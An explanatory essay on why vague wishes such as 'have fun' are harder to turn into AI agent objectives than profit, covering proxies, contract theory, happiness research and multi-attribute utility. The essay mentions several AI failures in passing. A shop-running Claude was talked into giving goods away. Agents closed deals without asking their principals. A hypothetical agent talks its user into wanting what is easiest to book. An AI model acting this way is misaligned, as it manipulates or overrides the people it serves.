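# Translating Vague Human Preferences into Objectives for AI Agents: Why "Have Fun" Is Harder to Specify than "Maximize Profit"

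## How a person's wish reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, booking or negotiating, to carry out somebody's goal. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal, a term from law and economics. Many agents now run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can follow requests in ordinary language. Principals therefore tend to state their goals loosely and leave a lot out, as they would with a colleague. But the agent has to choose between particular products, dates and prices, so it needs a more definite goal than the one it was given.

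Suppose one person tells an AI agent to run a small shop at a profit, and another tells an agent to arrange a fun Saturday with her friends. Each agent needs an objective, meaning whatever it actually uses to decide which of two outcomes is better. For the shop, this might be the account balance at the end of the month, but there is no comparably simple measure for the Saturday.

The principal cares about many features, or attributes, of the friends' Saturday, including what it costs, who comes, how far she has to travel, and whether she gets any rest. Economists describe how a person weighs attributes against each other with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. If bowling with five friends gets an 8 and an expensive dinner with two of them gets a 5, she would rather go bowling. As long as no risk is involved, the numbers only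 have to put the outcomes in the right order, and they need not measure happiness. Nobody has such a list of numbers in their head, and the utility function is a modelling device for describing what an agent would have to know.

Since the agent cannot look up the table, it often works with a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the principal wants. The number of friends who turn up is a proxy for a good Saturday, and this week's sales are a proxy for the shop's profit. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models the gap between a proxy and the real goal. The world has *L* attributes that matter, and the agent's objective depends on only *J* of them. If the Saturday principal cares about cost, company, travel and rest, but her agent's objective covers only cost and company, then *L* is 4 and *J* is 2. The agent has no reason to protect travel or rest, and under some conditions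 the damage from even a small omission has no upper limit.

### Two routes for an objective

One way to give an AI system an objective is through training. In reinforcement learning, designers write a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does, and the training process adjusts the system until it takes high-scoring actions more often. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that, ideally, this function gives the right value for every combination of a situation and an action. To build the shop agent this way, engineers could have a program run thousands of simulated shops and score each one by its profit. The scores would convey the objective, so the program would never have to read the word "profit".

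The other way is to write instructions for an already trained language model. The agent's brief is the written account of the principal's wishes that it receives, usually as a system prompt, a text the model gets before any conversation begins. Anthropic's *Project Vend* includes a real brief for a shop. In 2025 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude language models, worked with the evaluation company Andon Labs to have Claude run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The goal was one sentence, beginning "Your task is to generate profits from it". Most of the rest was facts about the business, such as its starting balance, bankruptcy if the balance fell below zero, room for about ten products in each slot, and an hourly charge for physical labour. The published portion contains no guidance on how much profit to give up for a happier customer.

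The second route, prompting, is the main concern here because it is open to ordinary principals, such as a shop owner who can write a paragraph but can't retrain a model. Training still matters, because the model that reads the paragraph has already been through it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) distinguishes a model's "inherent" preferences from those induced by a prompt, and points out that the inherent ones can affect how, and how far, the model follows the prompt.

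The office shop is probably an example of this. Customers talked Claude into issuing many discount codes, and it gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made the model far too willing to grant requests. That is a guess based on one month of one shop, run by a model that newer ones have since replaced, and Anthropic also attributed many of the mistakes to thin prompts and missing tools. Still, the shop illustrates why the definition of an objective includes the words "in fact". If an agent is told to "generate profits" and gives its stock away, it is either bad at judging what brings profit or choosing by something other than profit.

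AI companies deliberately shape this kind of reading. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to follow instructions. OpenAI trains its models towards this document but concedes that they do not fully match it. Part of the document sets defaults, the model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. Another part covers open-ended instructions to a model acting as an agent, which must fill in the details itself while keeping side effects under control. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which plays a similar role in training Claude, rejects "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness and calls for attention to people's deeper interests and intentions. It also recognises several principals: Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of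 those products. So a model asked for "a fun Saturday" already has many guesses about what people mean by such words, and some of those guesses come from a company that the person asking has never dealt with.

### From wish to result

A goal passes through roughly six stages: the wish, the questions the agent asks about it, the brief, the agent's actions, its dealings with others, and the result. Some agents skip some of these stages. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how agents may come to use the internet for people, describes a cycle in which a user submits a request, the system plans the task and finds suitable agents and tools, the agents confer and carry it out, and the results go back to the user. In its example, a user asks the system to book a flight to New York next weekend within their budget and has nothing more to do. The system starts planning without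 a separate stage for questions. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, included that stage. Claude interviewed each participant, and the answers were used to write a system prompt for that person's agent. The agents then haggled with each other, and the owners met to swap the goods.

Information can be lost at every stage, starting with the wish. The Saturday principal has slept badly all week but does not connect this with the weekend, so she never mentions needing rest. Questions can recover some of what she left out, but only on subjects that somebody thinks to raise. The interviews in Project Deal took less than ten minutes and did not always bring out much detail. One participant ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

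A written brief tends to lose the strength of a preference. If she tells the agent that she would rather not drive far, and the brief says "no long drives", a mild dislike has become a rule. The agent then passes over a lake an hour away that she would have loved. Once the agent starts to act, she can also lose the chance to object. For example, it could book a climbing wall for six and pay a nonrefundable deposit before she hears about it. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. The agent may therefore be unable to tell a sensible booking from a bad one.

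Her friends may have agents too. When the agents negotiate a plan, the easiest thing for each to concede is whatever its brief leaves out. Her agent has instructions about money and about getting everyone together, so it holds firm on both and concedes an eight o'clock start. She may have no chance to object, as in Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents closed deals without going back to their principals for approval. The last possible loss comes afterward, if she doesn't learn that the result could have been better. Participants in Project Deal who were represented by a weaker model got worse prices and did not notice. If she thinks her Saturday went fine, she has no reason to change the brief next time.

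### A willing agent can still fail

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party acts for another, which they call the principal-agent problem. In the classical version, the agent has interests of its own. Suppose the shop owner hires a human manager. The owner cannot see whether the manager spends the afternoon ringing suppliers or reading the paper, a problem known as hidden action or moral hazard. The owner also cannot tell how hard the work is for this manager, who may exaggerate it to get better terms. This second problem is known as hidden information, and it leads to adverse selection.

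The ideal remedy would be a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the manager's reward for every action in every situation. Without one, the owner can use incentives. In the extreme case, the owner in effect sells the shop to the manager, who pays a lump sum, then keeps all the profit, and so has every reason to run it well. According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, this gives the best possible outcome when the manager's private knowledge is about costs, provided the manager does not mind risk and can afford the sum. Those conditions usually fail, and the best available contract then gives up some of the manager's effort to leave the owner a decent share.

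Unlike an employee, an AI agent has no salary or leisure to protect, and in principle it shares the goal that its designer gives it. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, therefore describe a new principal-agent problem, in which the agent goes wrong because people cannot fully articulate their preferences. For example, a traveller asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys the cheapest ticket, which is nonrefundable and includes an extremely long layover that the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never ruled out.

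The classical remedies would not help this traveller, because the agent lacked information. It would have chosen the same ticket even with a bonus for finding a lower fare or closer supervision of how hard it searched. A model that Immorlica and colleagues call delegated search fits this case well. The person knows her utility function, *u*, but not which options are available, while the agent knows the options but not *u*. She sends the agent a stated utility function, *u′*, and it picks the option that scores highest on *u′*, but *u* determines what that option is worth to her.

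A hypothetical example shows how the difference between *u* and *u′* can leave a traveller worse off. Her stated goal is the lowest fare, but she also minds each hour of layover as much as paying a certain extra amount.

| Itinerary | Fare | Layover | Real cost at $20 an hour | Real cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 31 hours | $1,520 | $1,055 |
| B | $1,050 | 3 hours | $1,110 | $1,065 |
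| C | $1,400 | 1 hour | $1,420 | $1,405 |

The agent buys A, which is $410 worse than B for a traveller who would pay $20 to avoid an hour in an airport. If the traveller would pay only $5, A is the best ticket and the literal reading is correct. The break-even point is about $5.36 an hour, but travellers above and below it can make the same request for "the cheapest flight".

The model also includes training, through which the agent's designer can add a penalty that steers the agent away from certain options whatever the user has asked for. A penalty on layovers of more than a day would save the first traveller $410 and cost the second $10, which is a fair argument for such a default, at least if most travellers resemble these two. But Immorlica and colleagues point out that a person who expects the penalty has a reason to misstate her preferences to get round it, and this can leave her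 worse off when she does not know the options.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people cannot tell an AI agent everything that matters, for the same reasons that they cannot write complete contracts with each other. People fail to think of every relevant circumstance, may reasonably decide that working through more of them is not worth the effort, and cannot describe some of what they care about without ambiguity. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and should not count as accidents. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) restates the argument for language models and adds that human values would be hard to translate into a reward function even without these practical limits. The prompts that people wrote in Ellis and Huang's experiment averaged 239 characters, too short to cover many contingencies.

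The two versions of the problem overlap somewhat. Once an agent's objective differs from what the principal wants, agent and principal can work against each other, much as if the agent had interests of its own. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic". The shop agent's discounts may have been a mild case. But the remedy is different, because the agent had no private gain that the owner needed to outweigh with a better reward, and somebody only had to correct how it interpreted the instructions.

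A human travel agent would probably have asked about the layover, or avoided it without asking. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to implied terms, the unwritten obligations that law and custom add to any agreement. A person paid only to carry boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were writing in 2018 about systems that had little information beyond their reward. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about vases and layovers, and a current one might well warn the traveller about 31 hours in an airport. That general knowledge covers what most travellers want, but only this traveller can tell the agent whether she values an hour at $20 or $5.

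## Why profit is easier to measure than fun

The traveller with the 31-hour layover could at least put a price on an hour of waiting. A shop owner who asks for profit rarely has to do even that, because the things that make up profit already come in dollars. Over a chosen period, such as a month,

*profit = revenue − cost*

If the shop takes in $4,000 in March and its costs are $3,325, the profit is $675. An agent deciding how to fill a shelf can choose the product it expects to add the most to that number. The fun of a Saturday differs from profit in six ways.

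| Property | The shop's profit | The fun Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a common unit? | Dollars | None that covers cost, company, travel and rest |
| Do the parts add up? | Daily profits sum to the month's profit | Often not; one bad hour can spoil a day or leave no trace |
| Who can check it? | Anyone with the receipts | Mainly the person herself |
| When can anyone tell? | When the books close | That afternoon, that night or a year later, perhaps with different answers |
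| Is more always better? | Nearly always, for the owner | No, people get tired |
| Does the method change the value? | Not in the accounts | Often |

Much of the everyday difficulty arises because fun has no standard unit. To choose between a lake an hour away with five friends and a café round the corner with three, the agent needs to know how much driving an extra friend is worth, and there is no published rate for that. Breaking fun into attributes reduces the problem to a handful of such rates but does not supply them.

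Money is also unusual in that a surplus does no harm. An owner who earns $100 more than expected can save it or give it away, but adding a sixth activity to a Saturday leaves less time and energy for the other five.

The accounts record a sale won by lying to a customer the same way as an honest one. Owners may care a great deal about the difference, but they have to specify that separately. On the Saturday, how the agent arranges things affects how much fun the principal has. If she learns that one friend came only because her agent offered to pay for his dinner, she will probably enjoy his company less.

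Designers of AI systems often rely on the parts adding up. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual form of reward, in which the value of a whole course of action is the sum of a score for each step:

*U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(sₙ, aₙ)*

Here *s* is the situation at each step and *a* is the action. A shop's daily profits fit this form without adjustment. But nobody can score an hour's wait for a table until later, because whether it becomes a funny story or a grievance depends on how the rest of the evening goes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such sums cannot easily express preferences that stretch over time, such as wanting to keep a promise, unless the description of each step includes all the relevant history.

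### What accounting settles and what it leaves open

Profit is clear partly because accountants invented rules for measuring it. Suppose that in March the shop buys goods for $2,400, sells them for $4,000, and pays $900 in wages and fees. It also buys a $1,200 fridge that should last four years, and $500 of stock that it has not sold by the end of the month. Its bank balance falls by $1,000. Under ordinary accounting conventions, however, the shop has made a profit of $675, because the unsold stock is not yet a cost and only one forty-eighth of the fridge's price, or $25, counts as a cost for March.

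An agent whose objective is the bank balance at the end of the month does best to put off buying the fridge and let stock run down in the last week. Accounting conventions remove that incentive, but somebody still has to estimate how long the fridge will last. If the estimate is two years instead of four, March's profit falls to $650. Accounting standards settle most such questions in advance, though, so two accountants with the same receipts should reach similar figures.

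The standards do not specify the period over which the owner should maximise profit. A discount that loses $300 in March and then brings in $80 a month from returning customers is $60 behind at the end of June and $20 ahead at the end of July. An owner who plans to sell the business in May should refuse it, and one who plans to stay for ten years should probably accept. The owner who stays also has to decide how much less a dollar next year is worth than a dollar today.

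Risk needs a decision as well. Suppose one line of stock makes $500 for certain, while another makes $1,500 or loses $300 with equal chances. The second makes $600 on average, but an owner with $200 in the bank could lose the shop. "Maximize profit" does not choose between them. For that the agent needs a utility function, *u*, whose numbers do more than put outcomes in order. The gamble is better only if

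*u($1,500) − u($500) > u($500) − u(−$300)*

so the size of each gap now matters. An owner can handle most of this in one sentence of the brief, for instance "maximise total profit over the next twelve months and never let the balance fall below $1,000". After that the arithmetic takes over.

### The day as lived and the day as remembered

Someone could try to write similar rules for fun, but the obvious candidates conflict. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, how good or bad each moment feels as it happens, from remembered utility, how good or bad the person later judges the whole episode. The two can differ because memory doesn't simply add up the moments.

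*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an early sign that people do not judge an experience by adding up its moments. People judged episodes of discomfort from ratings, on a scale of 0 to 10, that a sufferer had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, even though the second adds five more minutes of discomfort. Summing the ratings gives 15 and 19, which would make the second series worse. Averaging the worst and last ratings gives 8 and 6, which matches the order people gave. Across all the episodes, the worst and last ratings together explained 94% of the variation in judgements, and adding duration explained only 3% more.

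The 1993 experiment tested whether people would act on judgements like these. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each went through two trials. In the short trial, a student held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14 °C, for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to about 15 °C. The experimenters varied which trial came first. The students used a dial to report their discomfort throughout, on a scale of 0 to 14. Afterward they had to choose which trial to repeat, although there was no third trial.

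Discomfort at 60 seconds was almost the same in both trials, at 8.44 in the short one and 8.34 in the long one. It fell by 2.65 points on average during the long trial's extra half-minute, but the water was still unpleasant. A student who wanted as little pain as possible would have picked the short trial, but 22 of the 32 picked the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by two points or more, 17 picked the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly. In a second version without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

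On average, the students judged correctly which trial was longer, but they gave duration little weight. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake and doubt that anyone, after 60 seconds, would choose slowly warming water over a dry towel. A doctor, however, could leave patients with a better memory of a procedure by adding a period of milder pain at the end. Few patients would agree to this in advance, but those who had tried both versions would generally choose the longer one. Kahneman and colleagues say there may be no straightforward answer about which preference should have authority.

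The cold-water findings came from small groups in a laboratory, and cold water is very different from a day out, but related studies found the same pattern elsewhere. Patients' judgements of colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes depended on the worst and final moments, with no significant effect of length. Viewers' overall ratings of short films, some of them pleasant (one showed penguins at play), depended on the peak and final moments, and tripling a film's length made no separate difference. However, Kahneman and colleagues expect duration to matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expected.

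Suppose the Saturday principal would rate the four hours of one plan at 7, 7, 7 and 6 out of 10, and the four hours of another at 4, 3, 4 and 9. The first plan has the higher total, 27 against 20, but the average of the highest and final ratings is higher for the second, 9 against 6.5. An agent that maximises experienced fun would book the first plan, and one that maximises remembered fun would book the second. Either is a defensible reading of "a fun Saturday", and no standards body has specified which to use.

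Both measures also depend on her ability to report how she feels. *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating* (Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein, 2003) questions whether people can do this. People feel something at every waking moment but notice it only now and then. When asked how they feel, they often infer the answer from whatever evidence is at hand. In one experiment the paper describes, students reported how many dates they had been on in the past month and how happy they had been. The correlation between the two answers was 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match) when the question about dates came first, but close to zero when the question about happiness came first. An agent that begins its Sunday questionnaire by asking whether the restaurant bill was reasonable may therefore get answers about her enjoyment that reflect the bill. Schooler and colleagues compare a person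 who cannot assess her own utility to a firm that tries to maximise profits without being able to measure them.

That comparison goes a little too far, because self-reports do carry information. Across 14 studies of a four-question happiness scale, people's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.41 to 0.66 with ratings by their friends and spouses, and at an average of 0.72 with their own later ratings. But those ratings were of how happy people are in general, and both they and their friends would have much less evidence for rating a single Saturday.

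### Goals that recede when people aim at them

A shopkeeper can think about profit all day without lowering it, but several philosophers have held that focusing on happiness can make it harder to reach. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick described a paradox of hedonism, in which the desire for pleasure defeats itself when it becomes too dominant. *Can you will yourself happier?* (Jarrett, 2013) quotes a similar, earlier point by John Stuart Mill, that happiness comes to people whose minds are "fixed on some object other than their own happiness". The social theorist Jon Elster later described a wider class of "states that are essentially by-products", usually illustrated by sleep and spontaneity, which people reach only as a side effect of doing something else.

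Schooler and colleagues tested the idea by having four groups listen to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. One group only listened, one was told to make themselves as happy as possible, one continuously moved a slider to show how happy they were, and one was told to do both. All participants rated their happiness and mood before and after the music, and adjusted a cartoon face between a frown and a smile. Monitoring happiness lowered it on both the numerical scale and the face, while trying to be happy mainly lowered reported mood.

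Schooler and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the result. The slider may have made people more accurate about a piece they were not enjoying, while those without it assumed afterward that they must feel better because they had just listened to music. The researchers chose Stravinsky because discordant music leaves listeners unsure how much they like it.

Their second study was a survey of 475 people about New Year's Eve 1999. People reported beforehand how much they expected to enjoy the night and, in the two months afterward, how much they had enjoyed it. Most (83%) were disappointed. Enjoyment fell short of expectations by 2.43 points on a 10-point scale for those planning a big party, 1.57 for those planning a small celebration, and 0.9 for those planning none. People who expected to spend more time on preparations were also more disappointed, but the effect of spending more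 money was not statistically significant.

The survey is weaker evidence than it looks because it measured enjoyment minus expected enjoyment. Someone who expected a 9 and had a 7 scores lower than someone who expected a 4 and had a 4, even though the first person had the better night. The survey is better evidence that high expectations lead to disappointment than that trying to have fun reduces fun.

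Ferguson and Sheldon (2012), in *Trying to Be Happier Really Can Work*, report the opposite result. As Jarrett describes their first experiment, 167 people listened for 12 minutes to either the *Rite* or an upbeat section of Copland's *Rodeo*. Half of each group tried to improve their mood, and half were told not to. The people who tried while listening to Copland finished in a better mood than everyone else. In a second experiment, 68 people came to a laboratory five times over two weeks to hear music they chose from a list. Those who tried to become happier ended up happier than they were at the start, while those who concentrated on the music did not.

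These experiments have weaknesses too. Jarrett points out that the first did not measure the change in mood, and that in the second, the group told to concentrate on the music started out slightly happier, which may have left less room to improve. The World Database of Happiness, a research archive, excludes Ferguson and Sheldon because they used no valid measure of happiness, which shows how far the field is from having anything like an accounting standard. The studies suggest that trying to feel happier is most likely to backfire when the activity itself is not clearly enjoyable. A Saturday with friends is probably more like listening to Copland than to Stravinsky, so trying to enjoy it is less likely to backfire.

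### When an agent does the aiming

The paradox concerns people who pursue their own happiness. Schooler and colleagues give three reasons for it: people have faulty theories about what will make them happy, they lose interest in an activity when they treat it as a means to happiness, and they keep checking whether it is working. The last two happen in the mind of the person pursuing happiness. If an agent pursues it for her, the principal can go bowling because she likes bowling. Hosts and parents already aim at other people's fun in this way, and a surprise party works partly because the guest of honour has no goal.

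Handing the planning to an agent does not correct the user's mistaken beliefs about what will make her happy. If she tells the agent that an expensive restaurant will make her happy, and she is wrong, the agent will still book it. The agent could also lead her to start monitoring her own enjoyment again. A phone that asks her to rate her enjoyment every half-hour interferes with it much as the slider did in the music experiment, but measuring experienced utility requires ratings of roughly that kind. Asking once, the next day, interferes less but measures only what she remembers. The survey of New Year's Eve also suggests that the agent should not describe its plan to her as the perfect Saturday.

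It is harder to say whether handing over the planning takes away some of the fun. For some groups, arguing about where to go is part of the day out, and an evening that a friend spends organising something is a kind of present to the others. None of the experiments on trying to be happy measured this. The survey found more disappointment among people who expected to spend longer preparing, but did not measure whether they enjoyed the preparations.

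How much of the planning an agent should do probably varies from one principal to another. If a principal likes planning, it is part of the outcome, and an identical Saturday arranged entirely by an agent is worth less to her. Her agent could call the bowling alley and compare prices while leaving the choice of activity to her and her friends. Some shop owners also enjoy running a shop, but their enjoyment does not appear in the profit, which is the same whoever does the planning.

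### Preferences that form when somebody asks

A measure of fun has to match the principal's preferences, which presupposes that those preferences exist. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, reviews experiments in which equivalent ways of asking about the same options produced systematically different answers. He argues that people often construct a preference while answering rather than report one they already had.

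Paul Slovic and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of the best-known experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers pairs of bets such as these, with chips worth 25 cents each:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 to win 12 chips | 1 in 12 to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12 to win 79 chips | 10 in 12 to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

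The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. Later they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the long shot. Favoring one bet when choosing and the other when pricing is called a preference reversal. In related studies, some people reversed so consistently that experimenters could take money from them repeatedly by trading bets with them in a circle.

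The main explanation is that people give more weight to whichever feature resembles the answer they have to produce. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from how much the bet could win and adjust downward too little for the odds. In a test Slovic cites, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when researchers replaced the cash prizes with things such as a week's cinema pass or dinner for two. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding with an experiment that addressed thirteen possible objections, including that people behave differently around psychologists, but the reversals remained.

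The same could happen to the Saturday principal. She might choose bowling when her agent asks whether she would rather go bowling or out to dinner, but name a higher price for dinner when it asks what she would pay for each, because she thinks about what restaurants charge. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews another set of reversals, between judging options side by side and judging them one at a time, so her choice might also depend on whether the agent presents its suggestions together or separately. A shop owner's attitude to a risky line of stock may also depend on how the agent asks about it, since the casino bets were in money.

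One reply is that people discover their preferences through practice, and most experiments test them before they have had any. Slovic himself reports that researchers eventually eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. *Preference discovery* (2025) describes an online experiment with fictitious goods, in which the experimenters decided beforehand how much each good was worth to each participant. Participants learned most of these values but not all, because trying new goods was costly, and they reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. Since the experimenters supplied the preferences, this shows that people can learn a preference that already exists, but not that they already have one about an unfamiliar way to spend a Saturday.

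In a related reply, summarised in *The Synthesis of Preference*, the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson argues that researchers exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, often by choosing methods likely to produce the effect, and that "inherent" preferences are common and important. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a response to him, argues that constructed preferences can still be stable. A person could work out her answer afresh each time and still reach the same one, if her values and the sort of question stayed the same.

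How much of a preference exists before an agent asks about it probably depends on the request. The principal has chosen hundreds of restaurants, and her taste in food is likely to survive a change of wording. She may have no view on whether to mix her colleagues with her school friends until somebody asks. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory proposed that people who run surveys about the environment should see themselves as architects of a defensible answer, not as archaeologists digging one up. An agent that interviews its principal is in a similar position, so it has some influence over what she ends up wanting.

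### Whether preferences are the right target

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) addresses that influence. It argues that an objective based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects a person's agency from one that gets her approval by shaping her wants. An agent might learn, for example, that it scores higher on such an objective when it first talks her into wanting whatever is easiest to book, because she then approves of its plans more often.

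Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to what they call the preferentist approach, on which an AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. They argue that a preference leaves out too much to be a good target. "She prefers bowling to dinner" ranks two options without giving the reason. If she wants to go bowling because Tom can't afford the restaurant, the agent should reconsider when Tom cancels, but an agent that has learned only the ranking has no reason to. They therefore treat preferences as the product of a process in which a person evaluates the options by several values, works out how to trade those values off where she can, and then decides.

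Sometimes a person cannot trade off the things she values. Suppose she has to choose between a day's climbing with friends and a day with her grandmother, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, adding a free lunch to the climbing would settle it. Often, though, she would still be torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and a utility function cannot represent it. If the function assigns the two days the same number, it must assign climbing with lunch a higher one, so the agent books the climbing even though she is still undecided.

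A person's preferences also change. When they change because she has learned something, the agent can aim at what she would want if she were better informed. But preferences can also drift or adapt to whatever is available, and then the later preference is no better informed than the earlier one. An agent that keeps satisfying her current preference may also help change it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with the standards appropriate to an AI system's role. A good general-purpose assistant should not presume to be certain what a person wants. It should recognise that some choices are hard, respect the values behind a request and take other people into account. In the example of the grandmother and the climbing wall, such an assistant would help her think through the choice and leave the decision to her. They argue that common training methods already work somewhat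 like this. People who rate a model's answers during training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which are standards for an assistant rather than records of what the raters want for themselves. The public documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave also look much more like a job description than a list of users' preferences.

The best reply starts from a concession by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who accept that optimising a single score can be appropriate in narrow contexts such as buying groceries or planning travel, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost or time against comfort. Running a small shop for a year is arguably narrow enough, and planning one Saturday probably is too, provided it does not involve the grandmother. But an agent that arranges every weekend for five years will affect which friends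 she keeps and what she comes to enjoy, so a score based on this year's preferences would guide it poorly.

Even an ideal assistant would need to know what its user likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and distinguish learning a user's preferences from learning how to help in light of them. Under their approach, the agent treats preferences as evidence about the user's values, but it still has to learn what those preferences are. The ideal of a good assistant is also at least as vague as "fun". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't define it definitively, and think that society will have to decide collectively what it involves. Preferences have a practical advantage, since the person who holds them can correct the agent when it gets them wrong.

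## Turning a wish into a measurable objective

An agent has to rank plans whether it treats preferences as its target or only as evidence. For example, it may have to compare going to a lake an hour away with five friends and going to a café round the corner with three. The standard way to build such a ranking from a person's own judgements is multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. It involves breaking a vague goal into attributes, measuring each one separately and combining the results.

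### Attributes, scales and weights

The Saturday principal starts by listing what matters to her: cost, company, travel and rest. She then scores each attribute from 0, for the worst level she expects, to 1, for the best. Cost and travel have natural scales, but company doesn't, so she measures it by the number of friends, which ignores who they are.

The weights come from the tradeoffs a person would accept. In *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, a set of lecture slides for engineers, Panchal asks how much of one objective a person would give up to improve another by a fixed amount. Suppose she would pay $40 for each extra friend, $25 to avoid an hour of driving and $30 for an hour of rest. At those prices, going from the worst option to the best is worth $100 on cost, $200 on company, $50 on travel and $150 on rest. Each attribute's weight is its share of the $500 total.

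| Attribute | Worst to best | Weight | Lake | Café |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100 to $0 | 0.2 | $40, scores 0.6 | $20, scores 0.8 |
| Company | 0 to 5 friends | 0.4 | 5 friends, scores 1 | 3 friends, scores 0.6 |
| Travel | 2 hours to 0 | 0.1 | 2 hours, scores 0 | none, scores 1 |
| Rest | 0 to 5 hours | 0.3 | 1 hour, scores 0.2 | 4 hours, scores 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | 1 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

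The last row uses the additive formula,

*u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ*

where each *u* on the right is an attribute's score and the weights *k* sum to 1. The café wins by 0.16, which is worth $80 at her own prices.

These weights depend on the ranges as well as on her tastes. If the most expensive plan cost $200 instead of $100, the weight on cost would rise from a fifth to a third, even though she values each dollar the same as before. So if an agent asks her to rate the importance of money from 1 to 10, it can't safely use her answer as a weight.

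She can check a weight by comparing a certain Saturday with a gamble. The certain Saturday has all five friends but the worst level of everything else. The gamble gives her a perfect Saturday with probability *p* and the worst possible one otherwise. In Panchal's account, the utility of the certain Saturday is the value of *p* at which she likes both options equally, so that value should equal the weight on company, 0.4. If she answers 0.7, either the formula does not fit her or, like the gamblers in Las Vegas, she answers differently when the question changes.

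Four attributes with five levels each make 625 possible Saturdays. Without some structure, she would have to judge them one at a time, but with the formula she needs only four scales and four weights. Keeney (1975) points out in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* that anyone using this method never has to trade off more than two attributes at once.

People have used the method on goals that sound almost as vague as fun. Keeney describes a case in which Yntema and Klem wanted to measure how safe it is to land an aircraft under different conditions. They built a utility function for each of twenty US Air Force pilots from three attributes: cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. Each pilot then chose one situation from each of forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem judged that the functions matched the choices satisfactorily. Keeney himself built a utility function for a nurse with no formal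 scientific training who ordered blood for a hospital. It weighed blood that doctors requested but could not get against blood that expired unused.

But the pilots had landed in all sorts of weather, and the nurse ordered blood as part of her job, while the person who wants a fun Saturday may never have thought about what an hour of rest is worth. Keeney calls measuring preferences the weakest link in applying decision analysis to problems with several objectives, and this is probably even truer of a day out.

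### Why the parts of a fun day don't add up

The additive formula is correct only if the principal's preferences meet a condition called additive independence. Two bets on a coin toss illustrate it. In the all-or-nothing bet, heads brings five friends and a good rest, and tails brings neither. In the one-or-the-other bet, heads brings five friends and no rest, and tails brings a good rest and no friends. Both bets give her an even chance of company and an even chance of rest, and they differ only in how the two are combined. Additive independence requires her to be indifferent between these bets, and the same must hold for any other levels of company and rest.

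She probably isn't indifferent, because when she is exhausted, five friends may be hardly better than none. Suppose company without rest is worth 0.3 to her, rest without company 0.2, and the two together 1. The all-or-nothing bet then averages 0.5 and the one-or-the-other bet only 0.25. Panchal calls attributes like these complements. Other parts of a Saturday are substitutes. If bowling alone is worth 0.8, karaoke alone 0.7, and both together 1, the one-or-the-other bet averages 0.75, which is more than the all-or-nothing bet's 0.5.

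An extra term can handle both cases. For company and rest,

*u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂*

where *k₁* is 0.3 and *k₂* is 0.2, so the last term adds up to 0.5 when she has both. For bowling and karaoke the same term subtracts up to 0.5.

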